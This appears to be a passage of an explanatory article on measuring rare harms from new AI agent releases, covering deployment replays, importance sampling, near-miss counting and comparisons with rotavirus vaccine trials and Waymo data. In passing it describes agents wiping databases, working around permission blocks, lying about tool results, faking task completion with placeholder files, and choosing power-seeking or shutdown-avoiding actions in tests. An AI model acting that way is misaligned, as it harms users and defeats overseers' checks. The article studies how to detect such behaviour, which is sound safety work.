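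The penalty for waiting can matter as much as the prior. QuantEcon's simulation assigns a penalty of 25 to each wrong decision and 1.25 to each observation. When the first of the two states is true, the rule stops after 2.8 observations on average and decides correctly 80% of the time. Doubling the penalty per observation makes the rule stop sooner and err more often. A realistic rule for testing an agent would also need to make this penalty depend on whether the new version is worse, because a longer test harms additional users only if it is.

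On the product with 100 million weekly sessions, another harm occurs within about an hour, so a company facing 6 harms against 3 can keep testing until all three priors lead to the same decision. On a product with 10,000 sessions a day, the next harm would take about 67 days, almost the full ten weeks the decision covers, so that company will have to decide mostly on its prior. It should fix the prior before the test and also publish the result under a more pessimistic one. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) similarly applies its test to drug safety data under several priors.

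## Estimating rare harm without waiting for it to happen to users

The tests described so far detect harm only after users have suffered it. A developer could avoid this by running the new version where it can't hurt anyone, or by counting events that happen before the harm. Either method must be able to distinguish one harm per million sessions from two, which a small A/B test can't do.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

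In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a model that hasn't been released yet. Williams and colleagues, whose preregistered search for new kinds of misbehaviour was part of the same project, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
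2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Write a fixed grading instruction for each known kind, have another model label the responses, and use the share it flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

They tried this on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about what a tool returned. One advantage over ordinary safety tests is that models seldom classify replayed conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 did so for 5.1% of them, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all conventional test tasks.

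The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 6.7, and half of forecasts are further off. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would misuse the browser as a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. GPT-5.2 had done this 11 times per 100,000, so assuming the same rate for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

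Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation forecasts would be more accurate than the previous model's rates. The forecasts scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse, and the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, so assuming no change worked well. The forecasts were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the categories that matter for a launch, but a team doesn't know beforehand which ones they will be.

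To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between the replayed rates and the real ones must come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

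Coding agents are harder to replay than chats because each step depends on what the last command returned. Letting an unreleased model run commands on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' replies. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex, and replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.5. The simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and replies, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

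### What a 1.5-fold error does to the search for a doubling

Suppose a team compares a forecast for the new version with the current version's known rate, and the logarithms of the forecast errors are normally distributed around zero. If the median error is a factor of 1.5, a quarter of forecasts are off by more than a factor of two. To keep false alarms at 5%, the team would have to ignore any forecast rise smaller than 2.7-fold, and it would catch a real doubling only 31% of the time. It would have 80% power only if the real rise were about 4.5-fold. The 21-fold miss suggests that large errors are more common than this calculation assumes.

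Replaying more conversations wouldn't help much, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the error from an unrealistic environment. Replaying both versions in the same environment could help if the environment distorts both rates by the same factor. Williams and colleagues give simulated and real rates for nine kinds of forbidden content at three changes of model, so this can be checked in 27 comparisons. The ratio of the simulated rates before and after a change differs from the real ratio by a median factor of 1.4, only slightly less than 1.5. In six comparisons the real rate more than doubled, rising 2.2-fold to 18-fold. The simulated rate also rose in all six, but only 1.4-fold to 1.9-fold.

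The running example's rate of one destructive action per million sessions is also far below what this method has measured. OpenAI puts the method's lower limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The example's rate is about 1 in 4 million turns, a twentieth of that limit. If the 120,000 coding sessions were as dangerous as the current version's ordinary sessions, they would contain 0.12 destructive actions on average.

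Even a perfect simulator would need 23.5 million sessions per version to detect the doubling, because replay doesn't reduce the number of harms that a comparison needs. But those harms don't happen to users, and a small company can run more sessions than its customers would ever start. Repeated runs from the same conversation share whatever makes it risky, so ten runs from one conversation provide less information than one run from each of ten conversations.

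### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling makes the harm frequent on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability that the real agent produces a particular session x, and let h(x) be 1 if that session is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The harm rate is the sum over all possible sessions:

p = Σ P(x) × h(x)

Now take an altered copy of the agent that produces session x with probability Q(x). Multiplying and dividing every term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

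p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the copy's sessions, in which each harmful session counts with the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The team can therefore run the copy n times and calculate

estimated p = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ)

This is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful session that the real agent can. A company that owns the model can easily compute the weights, because a language model gives a probability for any text, including text that another model wrote.

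Suppose the real agent destroys something in one session per million, always in the same way, and the copy does so in one session in ten. Each harmful session then has a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001. A thousand sessions of the copy contain about 100 harmful ones, whose weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one per million. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate, a precision that would take 111 million sessions with ordinary sampling. Detecting a doubling with 80% power requires a standard error of about 17% or less for each version, so in this ideal case a thousand sessions per version would be more than enough.

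The method becomes unreliable when there is more than one way to do harm and the copy prefers the wrong one:

| Kind of harm | Real agent | Copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a folder | 0.9 per million | 1 in 10 | 0.000009 |
| Wipes a database | 0.1 per million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

In 99% of tests with a thousand sessions, the copy never wipes a database, and the estimate is close to 0.9 per million. In the other 1%, one wiped database raises it to about 11 per million. The average over many tests is still 1 per million. But suppose the new version wipes databases 1.1 times per million sessions instead of 0.1, which doubles the total harm, while its altered copy behaves like the old version's copy. Then 99% of tests give about 0.9 per million for both versions and miss the rise.

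### How well importance sampling works on language models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the method on small open models with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once when asked 10,000 times, so sampling a single answer per request would have missed most of the requests that can produce harm.

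To build the copy, they shifted the model's internal activations in a direction that makes it less likely to refuse. They then tuned the strength of this shift, how much to blend the copy with the original, and how many words to generate before switching back to the original. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

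An independent test was less favourable. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a small story-writing model that produces a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. Forty estimates from 14,336 samples each were 35% too high on average. Single estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 per 100,000, against a true rate of 1.2. Ordinary sampling with as many stories would have had a standard deviation of 2.9, so using the altered copy made the estimates less precise here. In a test with requests about illegal goods, the average estimate was also too high, at 0.57%, more than double the 0.25% from ordinary sampling.

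Liu and colleagues propose a method that takes all its text from the original model. They pause the model at intervals and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful. Then they copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. Across three categories of harmful request, the average estimates were off by 14% to 26%. On the toxic stories, the best variant needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Even with that reduction, the running example would still need more than ten million sessions per version.

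Much rarer events can be estimated in simpler settings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, searched for random inputs that make a tiny model produce one particular next token (a word or part of one). The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and they checked their estimates against more than 4 billion ordinary samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the copy itself to favour the event. For the appearance of certain tokens with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, this was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. Their larger model had 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller one, with 128 samples per estimate, about one estimate in twenty was off by more than a factor of 16. Estimates with this much error can distinguish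 a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand, but cannot distinguish it from two in a million.

One of two obstacles to applying these results to a live coding agent is the length of its sessions. A session's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the copy's probability for each of 40 actions differs from the real agent's by 10% in the same direction, the session's weight changes 45-fold. Yang and colleagues describe this build-up as a central difficulty with long outputs. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but have not tested it.

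The other obstacle is that these estimates mostly concern a single request, while a company needs the average risk over all its sessions. The risk can depend heavily on a request's wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Suppose 10 sessions in every million start in a situation where the agent does harm 10% of the time, and the rest are safe, so the average is one harm per million sessions. A team that takes 10,000 starting points from its logs has only about a 10% chance of including one of the dangerous ones. If it includes none, it will find no risk, however precisely it measures the starting points it has.

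### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the dangerous queries that a small test doesn't contain. They measure the probability p that each test query produces the bad behaviour, and convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the riskiest queries the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. If S(ψ) is that share, then

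ln S(ψ) = a × ψ + b

where a is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the riskiest should be near the score that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast.

Along the line, the exponent of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the line predicts a p of 10⁻²·⁷ (1 in 460) for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1 in 60) for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

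Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about making dangerous substances to forecast the risk from the riskiest query among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of this kind for specific harmful outputs, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error. They also gave a model up to 100,000 different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how many of those instructions would lead it to choose the bad action were off by a factor of 11 on average.

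Errors of that size hide a doubling. The forecast also depends on just ten queries, which will differ between tests, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contained. The method seems more useful for the earlier question of whether a behaviour that never appeared in a thousand test queries is likely to appear in a hundred thousand real ones.

### Counting near misses

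Serious damage usually takes several steps, and a team can count one of the earlier ones. Before an agent wipes a database it has to issue a command that would wipe it. Sometimes a permission check blocks the command, or the user cancels it. If every harm passes through such a near miss, then

harm rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that end in harm

Suppose the current version has 100 near misses per million sessions and 1% of them end in harm, which gives one harm per million. If the new version has 200 near misses and the share stays at 1%, the harm doubles. Detecting the rise from 100 to 200 per million takes

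n = 7.85 × 0.0003 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

sessions per arm instead of 23.5 million. A product with 10,000 sessions a day could finish the test in 47 days rather than 13 years. The test still needs about 70 events, but they are near misses, and on average fewer than one of them would end in harm.

All of this depends on the share being the same in both arms:

| Version | Near misses per million | Share ending in harm | Harms per million |
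|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| New, same share | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| New, gives up when blocked | 200 | 0.5% | 1 |
| New, works around blocks | 100 | 2% | 2 |

In the third row, the test raises a false alarm because the new version tries more forbidden commands but accepts refusals more readily. The fourth row is worse, because the harm doubles while the number of near misses stays the same, so the test detects no change. A more capable model might well behave like this, since skill at getting past obstacles is part of what makes an agent useful.

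Confirming from live traffic that the share is unchanged would require observing about 70 harms, which brings back the original problem. The team can instead test this in a sandbox. It takes near misses from its logs, rebuilds the situation just before the command in an isolated copy, and lets each version continue from there. Detecting a rise in the share from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs per version. The product with 100 million weekly sessions would record 10,000 near misses a week to choose from.

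Statisticians use the same idea with more steps and call it multilevel splitting. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) write a rare probability as a product of larger ones, each the chance of reaching the next level from the one before. A one-in-a-million event might be split into six levels with a one-in-ten chance each. If the runs were independent, a thousand at each level would estimate the product to within about 23%, whereas 6,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly contain no event. Parulekar and Liu tested their version only on transformers with one to four layers. The method also needs a score that shows how close a run is to the event, and Yang and colleagues point out that there may be no natural score for how close an agent is to deleting important data.

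Choosing a near miss means trading frequency against closeness to the harm. Deletion commands are frequent, but nearly all of them are wanted, and their number may rise just because the agent does more work. Commands that would have wiped a production database are much closer to the harm but rarer. The near miss also has to cover the usual routes to the harm. If the team counts only explicit deletion commands, it won't notice a version that overwrites databases by restoring old backups. Counting a few harmless commands is a smaller problem than missing a route, provided that the detector doesn't flag so many that they obscure the dangerous ones.

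### Situations that a simulation leaves out

One objection to replays and sandboxes is that they lack the situations in which agents do real damage. DataTalks.Club lost its database because an agent worked from an outdated record of the site's infrastructure. A model that makes up plausible replies from tools wouldn't necessarily make up an outdated record. The judge that couldn't tell simulated Codex sessions from real ones looked at ordinary sessions, so a simulator that left out every one-in-a-million hazard would have done just as well. Williams and colleagues also used only sessions for which they had the full state of the code, and a copy of the code doesn't include the customer's production database.

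Some evidence suggests that forecasts are less accurate when the replayed conversations lack relevant situations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the replay with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots for short exchanges. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agent work, such as false claims to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

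The digital bank Nubank accepts this limit when it tests its customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) explains that the agent chooses its tools freely, but tools that depend on stored data return synthetic replies, so the simulation "deliberately stops at the tool boundary". The simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration before they reached customers. Nubank still relies on live evaluation to decide whether to deploy.

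The objection holds for the total rate of harm, which a simulation can't measure if it leaves out unknown dangers. It applies less to comparing how two versions handle known dangers, because the team can recreate those on purpose. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* did this with real incidents, such as the one in which placeholder files passed the user's check. Suppose a trap of this kind occurs in 10 of every million sessions and the current version falls into it 10% of the time, which again makes one harm per million. If the new version falls into it 20% of the time, about 200 sandbox runs per version will show the difference, however rare the trap is in real use, because every run includes it.

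The comparison covers only the traps on the team's list. A new version may run into those traps more often because it works for longer, or into new ones because it has a new tool. Past incidents may also be poor guides to future ones, since current products avoided harm in most of the reconstructed incidents. The company has good reason to hold back a new version that does worse in the sandbox, but one that does equally well has only been shown to handle the listed traps about as safely as the old version. The company will have to learn about other traps from real sessions.

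## The same problem in vaccine trials and self-driving cars

Vaccine makers and driverless-car companies have also had to look for small increases in rare, severe harm. Researchers in both fields made their calculations before they had the data, so we can use later events to check which parts were correct.

### RotaShield and the trials that were too small

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The US approved the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999 there were 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into the next. According to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*, 101 cases had been confirmed before the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine on 15 October. *Rotavirus Vaccines* puts the final estimate at one extra case per 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants, which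 most authors round to 1 in 10,000.

*Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* mentions a few cases among vaccinated infants in the trials before approval. There were too few for a significant difference, and the trials were not designed to study this harm. The manufacturer still listed intussusception in the package insert, and officials set up a search term for it in VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, which is where the 15 reports came from.

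The formula for two Poisson counts shows how far ordinary trials fall short. The planners of the next vaccine's trial assumed 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year without any vaccine, and 102 days of observation per child. That makes 1.4 cases per 10,000 infants in the control arm. RotaShield's excess would raise it to 2.4, so

n = 7.85 × 0.00038 / 0.0001² ≈ 300,000

infants per arm. If a trial had 10,000 infants in each arm, the conditional test would detect this rise about 1% of the time. It would have 80% power only for a rise of about ten cases per 10,000, ten times RotaShield's excess.

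Most RotaShield cases occurred within a week of a dose. Counting only those weeks cuts the background to 0.3 cases per 10,000 and the required sample to about 124,000 infants per arm, if all the excess cases fall within them. This helps because the later weeks of a vaccine trial add cases unrelated to the vaccine. Leaving out harmless agent sessions brings no such gain, since those sessions add no harmful events to the count.

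### Seventy thousand infants

When RotaShield failed, the drug company Merck was already testing a successor, RotaTeq. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial that followed. Over four years, more than 500 sites in 11 countries enrolled about 70,000 infants and gave half the vaccine and half a placebo. Infants got their first dose at 6 to 12 weeks old, partly because intussusception is still uncommon at that age, so the trial could detect an increase sooner.

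The vaccine had to pass two tests, the first of which ran throughout the trial. An independent board tracked cases in each arm and could recommend stopping as soon as the 95% interval for the rate ratio lay wholly above 1. For cases within 42 days of a dose, this is the two-sided conditional test, so six vaccine cases against none, or eight against one, would reach the limit. The planners deliberately did not correct for repeated checks because they preferred a false alarm to a missed danger.

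A second limit was meant to detect RotaShield's pattern. It compared vaccine cases from the first 7 days after each dose with placebo cases from the full 42 days. The vaccine arm then contributes 21 days per child and the placebo arm 102, so if the vaccine is harmless, each case has a 21/123, or 17%, chance of being a vaccine case. The probability of three vaccine cases in a row is 0.5%, so three vaccine cases and no placebo cases were enough to reach the limit.

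The other test came at the end, once 60,000 infants had completed follow-up. To pass, the vaccine needed an upper limit of 10 or less on the 95% interval for the rate ratio. Otherwise Merck would enrol more infants, 10,000 at a time, up to a total of 100,000. The planners expected about 8 cases among the first 60,000 infants. The vaccine would pass if four of the eight were in the vaccine group, but not if five were.

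A margin of ten seems very lax. A vaccine that really multiplied the risk by ten would cause about 12 extra cases per 10,000 infants, far more than RotaShield did. Heyse and colleagues say they chose the figure because they expected so few cases. The stopping limits gave most of the protection. In simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time, and the trial almost always stopped early if the vaccine multiplied the risk by six or more. With a vaccine that had RotaShield's risk profile, the trial reached a stopping limit 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which of two studies the profile came from.

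Those last figures are hard to reconcile with a requirement of 300,000 infants per arm. Much of the difference seems to come from the simulation's use of rate ratios to describe RotaShield's risk. *Intussusception following rotavirus vaccination* gives a 37-fold increase in the rate on days 3 to 7 after the first dose. At the background rate Merck assumed, those five days alone would produce 2.5 extra cases per 10,000 infants. That is more than the usual estimate for RotaShield's entire excess, so the simulation probably overstated the vaccine's risk.

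### What the trial could not exclude

*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports results for 34,035 infants in the vaccine arm and 34,003 in the placebo arm. Within 42 days of a dose, six cases occurred in the vaccine arm and five in the placebo arm. Within a year of the first dose, the totals were 12 and 15, respectively.

With six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group, the 95% interval for the rate ratio is about 0.3 to 5.0, before any adjustment for the stopping rules. The upper limit is well below ten. The vaccine group had 0.3 more cases per 10,000 infants, with an interval from 1.6 fewer to 2.2 more. The RotaTeq trial therefore could not exclude a total excess of 1 in 10,000, the same excess that had led to RotaShield's withdrawal.

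*Childhood Intussusception* nevertheless states that the large trials of RotaTeq and its competitor Rotarix excluded a risk like RotaShield's. This is defensible for the pattern of the risk. If RotaTeq had caused a 37-fold increase on those five days, the vaccine arm would have averaged about 13 cases, with about a 2% chance of six or fewer. If it had caused one extra case per 10,000 infants, the average would have been about 8, with a 29% chance of six or fewer.

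Pooling trials also doesn't settle whether rotavirus vaccines increase the risk of intussusception. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combines 25 trials and finds 11 cases in the vaccine groups and 9 in the placebo groups within 31 days. The estimated difference is 0.17 per 10,000, and the upper end of the interval is 1.5.

### Surveillance after licensing

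The newer vaccines do carry a small risk of intussusception. According to *Childhood Intussusception*, post-licensing studies in some countries found 1 to 2 extra cases per 100,000 infants for both vaccines. *The Apparent Lack of the Risk of Intussusception Immediately After Rotavirus Vaccination* places these findings in Australia and the United States for RotaTeq, and in Mexico and Brazil for Rotarix. A trial with the same 42-day windows would need about 6 million infants per arm to detect two extra cases per 100,000, and about 23 million to detect one.

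Surveillance avoids this problem by starting from the cases. In a self-controlled case series, researchers find children who had the illness and compare how often it began just after vaccination with how often it began at other times in the same children. *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccine (Rotavac) in Indian infants* used this design. Its planners calculated that 220 cases would give 80% power to detect a 1.75-fold risk in the week after a dose. At Merck's assumed background rate, about 440,000 infants followed for a year would produce 220 cases, but the researchers only have to trace the children who fell ill. They recruited 670 children with intussusception, of whom 311 met the conditions for the analysis.

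Surveillance reduces the work of recruitment and follow-up, but it still requires hundreds of cases. It also lacks random assignment. Intussusception becomes more common as infants grow older, so an analyst has to separate the effect of a dose from the effect of age.

Health records also contain false cases. Mini-Sentinel's *Monitoring for Intussusception after Two Rotavirus Vaccines by the PRISM Program*, the protocol for a US study of such records, has experts review patients' charts. One organisation that supplied data noticed a disproportionate number of cases in one state, and the protocol calls for checking whether the excess remains after that review. A company that finds half of its agents' recorded destructive actions at one customer would also have to check whether those actions were really destructive.

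### How many miles without a death

For driverless cars, the best-known calculation comes from the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, start from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the number of miles without a death that limits the cars' rate to the human one is

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

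That is the requirement if nobody dies, and it only shows that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock's other figures are much larger:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event, rate at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
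| Show a 20% improvement, 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly. They call even these figures optimistic, because developers will change the cars during the test and human driving is getting safer too. The death rate for human drivers fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They conclude that developers can't prove the cars are safe by test driving them before releasing them to the public.

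The billions of miles depend on the improvement being small. With a large improvement there are so few deaths that RAND's normal approximation breaks down, an objection that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) raises against this and two similar calculations. For cars with an 80% lower death rate, RAND's formula requires 177 million miles, which can't be right, since even a record without a single death takes 275 million. The exact Poisson limits avoid the problem:

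| Deaths seen | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Cars with an 80% lower death rate would have an 87% chance of two or fewer deaths in 578 million miles. So about 580 million miles should be enough to detect an improvement of that size, a twentieth of the miles needed in RAND's example of a 20% improvement.

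### What 271 million miles have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares the number of crashes with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages imply these counts:

| Crashes involving | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
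| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The reduction in serious crashes is far too large to be chance. With 3 crashes against 58, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. No one would have expected such a clear result at this mileage from RAND's table, because its main example was a 20% improvement.

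There is still too little data to compare deaths alone. Waymo acknowledges this and doesn't publish a separate comparison. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. If Waymo's cars were involved in none, the upper limit on their rate is 1.10, slightly above the human rate. If one of the three serious crashes killed someone, the limit is 1.75, and if each killed one person, it is 2.9. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

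Waymo must have passed RAND's figure of 275 million miles in July. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives just over 220 million through March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. But a single death raises the requirement to 435 million. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas isn't one of the five areas in the comparison, but Waymo counts crashes in those areas regardless of fault, so a similar death there could count.

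Dividing the data by city or crash type can also leave too few crashes to draw firm conclusions. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which is listed on its site as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none. Across all areas, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

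RAND was right that nobody could collect these miles before release. Waymo collected them while carrying passengers. When deciding whether to release new software, Waymo relies on other evidence, including simulation. In one study, researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method is similar to rebuilding past incidents in a sandbox and is limited in the same way, since it covers only crashes that people have already had.

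### How agent tests compare

| | RotaTeq trial | Waymo | A/B test of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be hurt | Infants whose parents enrolled them | Passengers and anyone else on the road | Users and their own customers |
| How fast the product changes | One formulation for four years | Many software releases, counted together | Sometimes within days |
| How harms come to light | Staff contact every family on fixed days | Companies must report crashes to a federal agency | Detectors and complaints |
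| Comparison | Randomised placebo arm | Records of human drivers | Randomised current version |

Parents agreed to enroll their children in the RotaTeq trial, and a board watched the counts to protect those children. Pedestrians near self-driving cars haven't agreed to any risk, and neither had the rental businesses whose records were in the PocketOS database. Most destroyed data can be restored or rebuilt, so an agent company can reasonably accept more risk in a test than a vaccine maker can. But that doesn't justify running the test without somebody outside the product team who has the authority to stop it.

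The speed of change is a bigger problem for agents. Waymo counts all its software releases together because splitting the miles would leave too little data. The combined data can show whether the service is safer than human drivers, but the purpose of an A/B test is to find out whether one version is worse than another. At Waymo's current rate of serious crashes, detecting a doubling between two releases would take about 2.1 billion miles with each, or some 21 years at the pace of spring 2026. For crashes with an airbag deployment, it would take 80 million miles with each, or about ten months. Even with its record, Waymo could hardly run the running example's test on its own cars before the software was out of date. A large agent product can collect enough sessions in days, provided that the base rate is low.

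Reporting was most complete in the vaccine trial. Staff called or visited each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose, and they completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. Crash reporting is also thorough for driverless cars, but less so for human drivers, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for this underreporting but doesn't correct the human rate of serious crashes. If anything, that omission makes its cars look worse than they are. Agent tests have no comparable reporting. A company can't telephone millions of users, but it could contact everyone whose session was flagged, in both arms and on the same schedule, and ask again a few weeks later about losses that nobody noticed at first.

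Unlike Waymo, an agent company can assign versions at random. Waymo adjusts its comparison with human drivers for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, and the human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. These differences would have to change the crash rate about twentyfold to explain away the result for serious injuries, which is implausible. Such differences could much more easily explain away a twofold change, so last year's logs make a poor control arm for an agent test.

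RotaShield's history also suggests how to respond to an inconclusive result. The few cases in its early trials were not statistically significant, but they led officials to prepare a search for that harm, and the vaccine was off the market within 14 months of its approval. Three wiped databases in the treatment arm and one in the control arm are also too few to prove that the treatment is harmful. A team that launches anyway can read the three sessions, set up a detector for whatever they have in common, and keep some users on the old version until it has enough cases to compare.
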